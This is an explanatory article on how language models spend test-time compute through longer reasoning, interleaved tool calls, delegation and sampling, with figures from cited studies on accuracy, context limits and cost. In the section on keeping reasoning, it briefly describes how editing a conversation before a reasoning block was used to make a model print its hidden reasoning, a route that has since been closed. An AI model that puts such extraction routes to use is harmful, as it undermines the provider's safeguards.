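# Test-time compute spent on interleaved reasoning, tool calls and recursive model calls: what it gains and what it costs in reliability

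## What are test-time compute, tool calls and delegated calls?

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while answering a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly one more pass through the network. The simplest way to use more compute on a question is therefore to let the model write more before it answers. This preliminary text is its chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described it as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, and pointed out that a problem with more steps can receive more computation this way.

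A model can also make a tool call, which is a request written in a fixed format, such as the name of a search function and the words to search for. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a model that requests the weather in Paris. The programmer's code fetches the temperature and sends it to the model along with everything that came before. If the model writes new reasoning after each result before deciding what to do next, its reasoning is interleaved with its tool calls. Without interleaving, the model reasons once at the start and makes any later calls without further reasoning.

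Delegation is a tool call in which the program being called is a language model. One model call, the orchestrator, divides the task, writes an instruction for each part and combines the results. Each instruction goes to a subagent, which is a model call with its own text to read. A subagent is often the same model as the orchestrator, started afresh. If subagents may call their own subagents, the delegation is recursive. The recursion depth is the number of levels of calls that the scaffold allows below the first.

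### The context window and its limits

A model keeps nothing between calls except the text that the scaffold resends. That text has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount that the model can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens (the length of several long novels) for the company's current models and 200,000 for its older ones. The user's messages, tool descriptions, tool results, the model's reasoning and the answer in progress all count towards the limit, though some older models drop the reasoning from earlier turns.

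Models use a full context window less well than a nearly empty one, an effect named in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma, a retrieval software company, tested 18 models on deliberately easy tasks, such as finding one planted sentence in a long document or copying a series of repeated words, and lengthened the input without making the tasks harder. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even when it was well within their nominal windows.

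Why this happens is less settled, and length may be the wrong thing to blame. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, divides a fixed total of attention over the text before it. The share that goes to the one relevant piece of text is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the score that the network gives to the relevant piece and each $s_j$ is the score of some other piece. A thousand irrelevant sentences with low scores add little to the sum in the denominator. A handful of near-copies of the relevant sentence can halve its share.

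Liu (2026) tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* by hiding a statement of the form "the secret code of the river is 4821" in other text. Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy in four of five small open models, and in one of them this held up to 32,000 tokens. At the same length, statements that gave the river a different code eliminated most of the accuracy. The loss also tracked the share of attention left on the true statement far more closely than it tracked length. But this is one artificial task on models with at most three billion parameters, and Liu measured attention without manipulating it, so the causal explanation is plausible but unproven.

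Results from larger models are mixed. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents and found that the typical model was clearly less accurate with 128,000 tokens of documents than with 32,000. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles and found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did about as well with some 790,000 tokens of context as with 99,000. Liu's account could explain the difference, since business documents probably contain many near-matches for any given question, while an unsolved puzzle contains no competing answer, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. Context rot seems to depend on the model, the task and, above all, what the extra text contains.

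When the window fills up, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold has a model summarise the earlier text and the work continues from the summary. In *Claude Code*, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool results, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The same guide warns that an aggressive summary can lose a detail whose importance appears only later. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) object in *Recursive Language Models* that compaction presumes some early details can safely be dropped, which is false for a task that needs nearly every line of a long input.

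### One task, three ways of spending compute

Suppose a user asks a model for the release years of five books: *A Gathering of Shadows*, *Sebring*, *The Room on Rue Amélie*, *The Calamity Club* and *The Night We Met*. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) used these titles in its comparison of a single agent with an orchestrator and its subagents. The first two books came out in 2016 and the third in 2018. The last two are novels from 2026. Suppose also that the model's training data end in mid-2025.

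With a longer chain of thought and no tools, the model works in one growing context that contains only the question and what it has written so far. It might recall who wrote *Sebring*, place the book among the author's other books and settle on 2016. If its first guess conflicts with something else it recalls, it can correct the guess. But all its information comes from the question or from the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights probably contain nothing about *The Calamity Club*, unless the training data happened to include an early announcement. Further reasoning may lead the model to say that it doesn't know the date, which is of some use, but any year it gives would be a guess.

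If the same model has a search tool and can reason between calls, it reads the question, reasons that *The Calamity Club* is unfamiliar, and requests a search. The scaffold returns a list of page titles, addresses and short excerpts. At the next step the model reads the question, its reasoning, its request and the list. If the list mixes a novel with other works of the same name, the model can search again with the word "novel" added, or open the publisher's page. The wording of the second search depends on the first one's results, so the model could not have planned it in advance. The model can learn a fact this way that was never in its training data. It can also learn that a page would not open, and try another.

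The price is that everything piles up in one context. By the time the model turns to the fifth book, it is reading the search results for the other four, which it no longer needs. Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that each book takes one tool call and that each call returns 10,000 tokens. The model then reads nothing but the question before its first call, 10,000 tokens of results before its second, and so on up to 50,000 before its final answer. Over the six steps this comes to 150,000 tokens of results, most of them read more than once. For $n$ books with $r$ tokens each, the total is

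$$r \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

and the context at the end holds $rn$. Fifty books would put half a million tokens in front of the model. Providers can store text that the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again, but as Anthropic's guide to context windows notes, the stored text still takes up room in the window.

Under delegation, the orchestrator reads the question and writes five instructions, one for each title. Each subagent reads a general instruction and its own title. It then searches, reasons about the results and returns an answer that may be a single line. The orchestrator reads the five short answers and combines them. On the same assumptions, the subagents together read 50,000 tokens of results, or $rn$, and no context holds more than 10,000. The subagents can also work at the same time. Delegation saves the most tokens when tool results are long and answers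 are short. According to Anthropic's guide to context engineering, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

Keeping contexts separate saves space but limits the information available to each call. A subagent instructed to "find the release year of *The Night We Met*" does not receive the user's question, so it cannot determine that the user was asking about books. In the set-up that Stojanovska and colleagues used, the orchestrator receives a subagent's final answer but none of its searches. If two pages failed to open and the subagent guessed, that information reaches the orchestrator only if the subagent includes it in its answer.

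Looking up five books is easy to delegate because no lookup depends on another. If the user had asked for the release year of one book and then for the winner of a prize in that year, the model could not have sent the second instruction until it had the first answer.

Five books don't need recursion either, although a subagent could in principle ask a subagent of its own to read a long web page. Recursion begins to make sense for a catalogue of fifty thousand books, which is too long for any context window. An orchestrator could assign a section to each subagent, and a subagent whose section was still too long could divide it among subagents of its own. The recursive language model (RLM) of Zhang and colleagues is a scaffold for such long inputs. It keeps the prompt as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code that calls models on parts of it.

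### Sampling many answers in parallel

Another common way to spend test-time compute is for the scaffold to give the model the same whole question many times and pick one of the answers. This is easy to confuse with delegation because it also runs many model calls at once. The scaffold can pick by majority vote or with a scoring model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI used both methods for its o1 results, taking a vote among 64 answers in one set-up and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function in another.

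In parallel sampling, every call works on the entire task without using another call's work, whereas in delegation each call does part of the task and the final answer depends on all of them. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) contrasts two products of that year, *Grok 4 Heavy*, which ran several copies of a model on the same problem, and *Claude Research*, which gave its copies different subtasks.

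For the five books, a vote helps when the model's memory is imperfect but usually right. If most of 21 chains of thought arrive at 2018 for *The Room on Rue Amélie*, the vote discards the occasional errors. For *The Calamity Club*, it collects 21 guesses, which may well agree because they all come from the same weights. Sampling adds outside information only if the chains can search. The methods can be combined freely, so a scaffold can let each chain search, or run an orchestrator and its subagents several times and vote on the results.

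### From prompts to trained behaviour

Two papers from 2022 introduced the basic patterns using only prompting. In January, Wei and colleagues placed a few worked examples in the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic problems, with the reasoning written out in each. Large models then wrote out reasoning for new problems too. To test whether extra compute helped by itself, Wei and colleagues also had the model write a row of dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the model extra tokens with no content, and it did about as well as with no reasoning. In October, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argued in *ReAct* that a chain of thought has no contact with the outside world, so an invented fact early on can carry through to the answer. Their prompts showed the model how to alternate between a thought, an action such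 as a Wikipedia search, and an observation, which is the text that the action returns.

Reasoning models moved the first of these patterns from the prompt into training. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, to get better at using its chain of thought to break hard steps into simpler ones, catch mistakes and change approach when stuck. The announcement also treated "train-time compute" and "test-time compute" as two separate things to increase. Tool use followed in April 2025 with o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI (2025) trained by reinforcement learning to decide when and how to call tools. These models could search again after reading a first set of results. Anthropic's earlier models did their extended reasoning before they began a response, so for a time the company offered a workaround,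 a "think" tool that let them stop and reason in the middle of a long series of calls. Its current models reason between calls automatically when they set their own amount of reasoning.

Training for delegation came later and is less developed. In August 2025 Epoch AI observed that *Claude Research* still depended on elaborate prompts that fixed the subagents' roles and number, and predicted that developers would replace such rules with models trained to divide up work. Zhang and colleagues have since done this on a small scale. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger model in their recursive scaffold. The training concentrated on the top-level model, which has to write the code and launch the calls, because they reasoned that answering one of those calls takes roughly the same skill as answering any other question.

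## How does reasoning between tool calls differ from reasoning for longer?

A model that uses tools works in a loop. Write $H_t$ for the history at step $t$, meaning all the text that the model can read at that point. At the start this is the prompt and the descriptions of the tools. The model reads $H_t$, writes some reasoning $r_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, such as a search. The scaffold carries out the action and returns an observation $o_t$, and all three join the history:

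$$H_{t+1} = (H_t,\ r_t,\ a_t,\ o_t)$$

The model then reads the longer history and repeats the cycle until its action is a final answer or it reaches a step limit. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation. In the earlier example of *The Calamity Club*, $r_1$ is the remark that the title is unfamiliar, $a_1$ is the search, and $o_1$ is the list of pages, which $r_2$ can depend on.

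A longer chain of thought is the same process as reasoning between tool calls, but without the tool results. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) defines it as the special case in which the model is allowed to write text but not to run code.

A tool can also hold information that never enters the history. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, the model runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its variables between calls. The model could build a table of a million rows in one step and print three of them in the next, and only those three rows would take up space in its context. The formal definition of a tool in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) also allows the tool's memory to contain the input from the start, which is how a recursive language model stores its prompt.

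### Why more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

Let $Z$ be some fact about the world, $X$ the prompt, $\theta$ the model's weights and $C$ a chain of thought. The model writes $C$ from $X$, $\theta$ and some random numbers that have nothing to do with $Z$. For anyone who already has the prompt and the weights, $C$ therefore contains no further information about the fact:

$$I(Z;\, C \mid X, \theta) = 0$$

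Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves a version of this for a model that diagnoses a pupil's misunderstanding of algebra from their answers. Suppose a pupil says that $2^2$ is 4. They may understand squaring, or think it means doubling. No amount of reasoning about that answer will show which is true, but asking the pupil for $3^2$ will.

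Having several models discuss the question doesn't help either. According to a theorem in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), the information their answers contain about the evidence can fall from round to round, but it can't grow without new evidence.

An observation is different because it depends on the world as well as on the model. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, express what it adds, in slightly different symbols, as

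$$I(Z;\, o_t \mid H_t, r_t, a_t) \ge 0$$

This is above zero whenever the result still depends on the fact once the earlier text is taken into account. But it is an average over all possible results, so a single out-of-date page can still leave the model further from the truth than before.

Longer reasoning helps with mathematics despite this limit, because mutual information describes an ideal reader who has already drawn every conclusion that the prompt and weights allow. The thousandth prime number follows from the definition of a prime, so that reader would already know it, while a real model may have no idea of the answer until it has done the work. For reasoning without tools, Kim and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty in the model's own predictions, which can fall without outside help. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*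 (2026) similarly argues that extra computation can improve access to information that is already present, but only new observations or outside checks can add to it. The limit therefore matters a great deal for questions about the world, but hardly at all for a puzzle that states everything needed to solve it.

### Facts, exact computation and feedback

A search can supply facts that were not in the model's training data, such as the date of *The Calamity Club*, and facts that were in the data but that the model did not memorise. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025; listed by ICLR as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*) proves that a model's number of parameters limits how many facts it can memorise, but not how many it can look up. This result is about capacity, and whether a retrieved fact is true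 still depends on the source.

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) uses a geometry problem as an example of exact computation. A polygon has $m$ sides of one length and $n$ sides of another, and all its corners must lie on a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The task is to count the pairs $(m, n)$, with each number up to 100, that make this possible. The model derived an equation that it had no neat way to solve, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned 940.

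Strictly speaking, 940 was not new information, because it follows from the question. In principle, the model could have worked it out without a tool. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But using the interpreter takes fewer tokens and is more accurate. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, while checking them one by one in text would take many millions, with a chance of error at each.

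Feedback is information about the model's own work. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, a user reports that a login test fails once the system has been running for an hour. The model finds that the code never refreshes an expired login token and edits the file to fix this. If it reruns the test, the result will show whether the fix worked.

A model can also check its work by rereading it, but Kim and colleagues found this unreliable in small open models answering mathematics questions. Models without training in reasoning recovered from a wrong approach in fewer than 1% of their answers, nearly always after an obvious contradiction. Reasoning models also questioned their work when nothing had visibly gone wrong, but only about a quarter of those doubts came when the model was on a wrong path, as judged by GPT-5. The doubts were still useful, since about 15%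 of failed attempts went on to reach the right answer when the researchers cut them off partway and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" Today's best models may judge their own work better, but a failing test reveals an error whether or not the model had any doubts.

A passing test is weaker evidence because it covers only what the test measures. For example, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a proof is valid. But if a model mistranslated the problem from English into Lean's language, it may have proved something other than the original problem. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) notes that a successful compilation does not show that the translation is right.

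### What the proofs of 2025 assume

Lin and Xu aim to prove that tools let a model do things it could not do with text alone. They consider only the runs that a model produces with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$, because a language model gives almost any string of text a minute chance of appearing.

For their first theorem they imagine a tool that answers each new query with a random string of $m$ bits and gives the same string if the query comes again. A model with the tool only has to ask. Without it, the same model has to guess. If $y^*$ is a successful run that contains the string, then

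$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^*) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

The chance of correctly guessing a string of 100 bits is less than one in $10^{30}$. A model with the tool can still choose not to use it, so it can produce every run the text-only model can, as well as runs that use the tool.

The proof assumes that the tool is consistent and, more importantly, that nothing else can produce its answers. The second assumption is reasonable for a web page the model has never seen, but less so for a Python interpreter, since a model could in principle work through a program's steps in text.

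The second theorem covers that case by limiting the number of tokens. For any limit $B$, some version of the problem is so large that a written-out solution exceeds $B$, while the program that solves it is no longer than before. The theorem assumes that the model can find the right program, and it counts only tokens, not the program's running time. *T1* (2025) contains a related result for models that check whether $a + b = c$. The weights have to store a great deal about the table of sums unless the model has a tool that checks sums, in which case they don't need to store any of it. The result for the model with the tool is almost true by definition.

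Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. It solved 82% of them at least once, against 68% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B without tools. Of all 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the tool-using model and 1.8% only by the ordinary one. The tool-using model therefore lost some problems in practice, although the theorem allows for no loss.

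The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the tool-using model received extra training. Earlier research found that extra training on text alone tends to improve a model's first attempt, but that this advantage disappears when the model gets many attempts. If that holds here, the training can't easily explain a gap that was still 14 points after 256 attempts, but comparing against a text-only model with the same training would have been a cleaner test.

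### Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

The formula for the history assumes that $r_t$ stays in it. In practice this is up to the scaffold and the provider.

Anthropic counts everything from a user's message to the model's final answer as one turn, however many tool calls it contains. Within that turn, the programmer must send back every block of reasoning, complete and unmodified, along with the tool results, so that the model can continue from where it stopped. When the user sends a new message, most current Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, which takes up space in the context window, while older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 discard it.

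Programmers who use Claude receive its reasoning only in encrypted form, with a summary if they ask for one. Since August 2026, new accounts using several Claude models have been unable to edit the conversation before a block of reasoning and then send that block back. Such edits had been a way to make the model print its private reasoning, which others could then use to train their own models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* presents the rule as a defence against competitors. Programmers can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, presumably because it has to work things out again.

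Dropping earlier reasoning can also lower accuracy. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTool*, trained small open models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, and compared runs that kept the earlier reasoning with runs that passed on only the tool results. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy was 30.0% with the earlier reasoning and 25.8% without it. That difference is little more than one of the year's 30 problems, but keeping the reasoning gave better results on all seven tests.

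Wang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. When they deleted all the reasoning from earlier steps, the average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100 and token use fell by 63%. But most of the gain came from the security tasks, where deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the score by 20 points. Such a small change should not matter so much, so something unusual may have lowered the original agent's score on those tasks. Deleting the reasoning made no difference on the coding tasks.

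A more controlled experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues restarted the agent from fixed points in its work and varied only what it could read:

| Reasoning available to the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| The latest step only | 0.872 |
| All except the latest step | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

In a separate case, the agent had already written the relevant code to a file, and clearing the later reasoning did not change its score. The researchers concluded that reasoning matters while it is the only record of a plan or an intermediate result.

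That would also explain why He and colleagues found that keeping the reasoning helped. A model halfway through a mathematics problem may have conditions and partial results that appear only in its reasoning, while an agent that edits documents leaves most of its work in the documents. Anthropic states that keeping reasoning never harms performance. The evidence from DeepSeek's model gives some reason to doubt this, but a scaffold that keeps at least the latest reasoning seems to run little risk.

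### How reinforcement learning trains the loop

A model can do worse with a tool it hasn't been trained to use. When He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a code interpreter without training the model to use it, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 51.9% to 18.0%.

In the simplest form of training, the model makes many complete runs and a program scores each final answer. The training then makes the choices in successful runs more likely and those in unsuccessful runs less likely. The probability of a whole run is a product of two kinds of factor:

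$$p_\theta(\text{run}) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid H_t)\; P(o_t \mid H_t, r_t, a_t)$$

The first factor, $\pi_\theta$, is the probability that the model writes a particular piece of reasoning and a particular action. The second is the probability that the tool returns a particular result. (If the tool has a memory, this depends on its contents too.) Training adjusts the weights $\theta$, and the tool's behaviour does not depend on them. When one takes the logarithm and differentiates, the tool's part disappears:

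$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{run}) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid H_t)$$

This is why training usually leaves tool output out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A mask gives a weight of one to each token the model wrote and zero to each token a tool returned. The model still reads the tool's text and can learn to respond to it. Without the mask, a successful run would train the model to produce web pages and error messages itself, which is close to training it to invent them. A failed run would penalise the model for text it didn't write. Lin and Xu mention that an earlier system, *Search-R1*, used such a mask to keep its training stable.

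A single score at the end gives little indication of which step deserved the credit, so He and colleagues scored each step. They gave the model the history from a successful example and compared the code it wrote next with the code in the example. They checked the reasoning only for its format. A weakness of this method is that correct code can look nothing like the example. They also added faults to some of the examples, such as broken code or a false timeout, so that the model would learn to recover.

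On the 2024 AIME, most of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement came before reinforcement learning began. The model scored 15.0% after training on examples with tool calls but no reasoning between them, and 38.3% after training on examples that included such reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its score only to 40.4%, though it helped much more on some other tests and made the results worse on one. Another reasoning model had produced the reasoning in the examples, so much of the gain came from imitation.

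The reward can also go wrong in less obvious ways. Lin and Xu noticed that their model did most of its reasoning in text and ran code only near the end, so they added a small bonus for running it earlier. Training collapsed. Their method made eight attempts at each problem and judged each attempt against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If all eight attempts are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out, leaving only the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes this small bonus count as much as correctness normally would. About half of the correct answers get a negative $A_i$ because they ran code later than the rest.

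Lin and Xu solved this by adding the bonus after the division and capping it. The model then ran its first code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy did not measurably change, so switching between reasoning and tools more often evidently did not help by itself on these problems.

### Risks that longer thinking does not have

Reasoning between tool calls, like a longer chain of thought, can waste tokens, carry an early mistake forward and end in a wrong answer. Tools add another source of error. A search may fail, or it may return a page about a different book with the same title. The model's memory may also be wrong, so always trusting one or the other won't work. *MemToC* (2026) tests this choice with 542 factual questions, in cases where the tool's answer conflicts with what the model remembers. Further training made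 models better at picking the correct source, but it often made them worse at declining to answer when they should.

Tool results also fill the context window, as in the example of the five books. The user pays for the text the model reads as well as for the search itself, and *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts both in the cost of a search agent. A long chain of thought also takes up room in the window, but the model wrote that text while working on the question. A web page may be mostly menus and advertisements, or it may contain several plausible wrong dates for the book, the kind of near-match that hurt performance in Liu's experiment with secret codes.

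The most serious difference is that tool calls can have effects outside the model that can't be undone. A model can correct a bad reasoning step by writing another sentence, and a scaffold can discard a whole chain of thought and start again, but neither method will restore a deleted file that had no backup or recall an email. This makes some of the usual ways of spending more compute dangerous. Sampling 64 answers and taking a vote is harmless if each answer is only text, but if each run can place an order, the runs may place 64 orders when the user wanted one.

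Dropping part of the history can create the same problem within a single run. When Wang and colleagues hid an error message that their agent had already seen, the agent ran another command and got the same error. Repeating a command that only reads a file uses a few tokens, but if the missing text had been the confirmation of a bank transfer, the agent might have sent the money twice.

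## How much do results improve when more tool calls are allowed?

A scaffold usually limits the number of calls, tokens or seconds that the loop of reasoning and tool calls can use. Raising the limit costs nothing by itself, because the user pays only for what the model uses. Whether it improves results depends first on whether the model was reaching the limit, and the web search agents of 2025 mostly did not reach theirs.

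### Searching the web with a higher limit

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. Liu and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on these questions with two tools, one that searches and returns short excerpts and one that opens a page. Both tools had the same call limit, and the model did not see a running count of its calls.

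| Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |

Without tools, the model got 6.3% right. Allowing ten calls of each kind added four percentage points, and allowing ninety more of each added about two. The second gain is a little uncertain because repeated runs at the highest limit varied by about one point.

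The agent rarely used the extra calls. It averaged 14 searches whether the limit was 30 or 100, and with a limit of 50 it ran out on only 0.8% of the questions. It usually stopped because its answer seemed good enough or further progress seemed unlikely. The table therefore shows the effect of raising the limit, which is not the same as the effect of searching more.

The costs in the last column combine tokens and tools. If the agent calls tool $i$ a total of $c_i$ times at a price of $P_i$ per call, a question costs

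$$C = C_{\text{tokens}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

Liu and colleagues priced tokens at the provider's rates, including its discount for text that the model has already processed, and priced every search and every page at a tenth of a cent. At the limit of 100, the tools account for only about 1.6 of the 9.9 cents. The rest pays for the model's reading and writing, so a comparison that counted only tool calls would leave out most of the cost.

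### Telling the agent how much is left

Liu and colleagues then added a Budget Tracker, a few lines after each tool result that give the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 10, this raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. The plain agent reached about the same accuracy with a limit of 100, but it cost 9.9 cents per question instead of 6.8. With a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy to 14.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved by one or two points.

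The tracker gives the agent advice as well as a count. Its opening instructions recommend three to five varied searches at a time while more than 70% of the budget remains, and a single narrow one when less than 30% is left. Some of the gain may come from this advice, which would probably help even without the count. Liu and colleagues didn't test the two separately. Even with the tracker, raising the limit tenfold added less than two points.

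Their larger system, BATS, uses far more of its budget. It sorts the clues in a question into those that can suggest candidates and those that can only confirm one, and keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When the model proposes an answer, BATS prompts it to check the answer against each clue and then accept it, continue, or start again from a summary. This repeats until the budget for one of the tools runs out, and a model then picks one of the accepted answers.

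BATS got 24.6% of BrowseComp right with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly double the plain agent's score at the same limit. But it made 87 searches and opened 14 pages per question, and it cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the plain agent. A fairer comparison is with the plain agent run repeatedly until it has spent the same budget, with the final answer chosen by vote. BATS scored higher than this too, at every budget tested on a sample of 200 questions. On a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, a version of BATS that stopped at its first accepted answer got 37% right for about 23 cents per question, while voting cost more than 50 cents to match that.

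### When the limit interrupts the work

Coding agents behave differently because they tend to keep going until something stops them. In the same paper, Gemini 3 Flash could run a limited number of commands while working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects.

| Limit on commands | Solved, no tracker | Commands used | Solved, with tracker | Commands used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
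| 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 55.4% | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | not tested | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 70.0% | 55.1 |

Raising the limit from 50 to 70 commands solved another 26% of the tasks and cost only 17% more. Under the limit of 50, the agent used 46 commands on average, so it must often have run out before finishing. This probably also explains why the tracker helped so much here. Without a count of its remaining commands, an agent may use its last five on more tests and submit nothing, when it could have submitted the fix it already had.

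By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed fewer than seven calls per task at a simulated shop's customer service desk, and its results were identical with limits of 30 and 50.

So the same increase in the tool-call limit can improve results by 26 points or not at all. To conclude that a task doesn't benefit from more calls, one needs to know how many the agent actually made.

### Why further searches bring less and less

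Some flattening would happen even with a perfect searcher. Suppose that each search has a 5% chance of finding the missing page, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ searches finds it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

The chance of success is then 40% after ten searches, 92% after fifty and 99% after a hundred, so the second fifty add only seven percentage points. Real searches are not independent, since a reworded query often returns the same pages. If only one query in three finds anything new, a hundred searches are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the chance of success falls to 82%. The checklist in BATS is partly meant to prevent such repetition by recording failed searches.

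Another likely cause is that the context fills up, partly with near-matches, but this can't explain the plateau on BrowseComp, because Liu and colleagues' scaffold kept only the latest tool result. When they let BATS keep the older results, accuracy barely changed (24.3% instead of 24.6%), although the model reread more than twice as much stored text. An agent that keeps everything for several hundred calls may well do worse.

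The main cause in these experiments seems to be that the agent can't reliably tell when to stop. A failing software test shows that the work isn't finished, but a wrong answer to a BrowseComp question can look much like a right one. BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6% when it carried on and chose among several accepted answers. Carrying on after an accepted answer can only help if that answer was wrong, so the check must have passed many wrong answers.

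Simply telling the agent to continue improves its results for a while. Liu and colleagues responded to each proposed answer with a reminder that budget remained and an instruction to explore other sources. The plain agent improved and then levelled off again, while the agent with the tracker kept improving for longer.

### Thinking longer at each step

An agent can also use more compute on each call by reasoning for longer before it acts. *DeepTool* varied the number of tokens that small mathematics models could write before each piece of code, and compared the results with those of a version trained to write code without reasoning first.

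Accuracy rose with the thinking allowance, steeply at first and then more slowly. It levelled off early on the easier tests but kept rising on the harder ones. For Qwen2.5-7B without reinforcement learning, thinking raised the score from 45.6% to 68.1% on problems from the 2023 AMC, an American school competition, but only from 43.1% to 44.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

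Very small thinking allowances could give worse results than no thinking at all, especially on the harder tests, which He and colleagues attribute to shallow or truncated reasoning. The comparison is also a slightly unfair test of brief thinking, because the model had learned from examples with long reasoning, while the version without thinking was trained separately. A model trained to think briefly might not do worse in the same way.

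To weigh the gain against its price, He and colleagues calculated

$$\text{Eff} = \frac{A_{\text{thinking}} - A_{\text{none}}}{\text{tokens per problem}} \times 1000$$

where $A$ is accuracy. This measure rises and then falls as the allowance grows, and its peak is easy to misread as the best place to stop. Suppose that accuracy is 15% without thinking, 35% with 4,000 tokens and 38% with 8,000. The measure falls from 5 points per thousand tokens to 2.9, although accuracy is still rising. The second 4,000 tokens bought three points, or 0.75 per thousand, and whether that is worth paying depends on how much a correct answer is worth.

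### Time as the budget

Tokens and calls both leave out the time that a tool takes to respond. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, therefore measured the budget in seconds. If $g_i$ is the time the model spends writing at step $i$ and $d_i$ is the time it waits for the tool, a run of $N$ steps takes

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i + d_i)$$

When time is limited, the tool's response time affects which model is the better choice. Suppose a small model writes for one second per step and a large one for three. If the tool responds instantly, the small model completes 100 steps in 100 seconds and the large one 33. If the tool takes 50 seconds, each model completes about 11 steps in ten minutes, so the small model's speed gives it almost no advantage.

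Ma and colleagues found roughly this pattern in four text adventure games, where a player types commands and scores points for progress. The games included *Zork*. They tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and added delays to the games' replies. In *Detective*, with no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion. With a delay of about 50 seconds per command, the largest model was best in all four games. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at every delay, so speed helped only models that could already play reasonably well.

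Extra time also helped much more on some tasks than on others. Scores in the games kept rising as the budget grew, because a player has to explore to find points. But when models had to write and train a small machine-learning program, for example to classify leaves, giving them up to five times the basic allowance made little difference. The first few versions of the code mostly determined the result.

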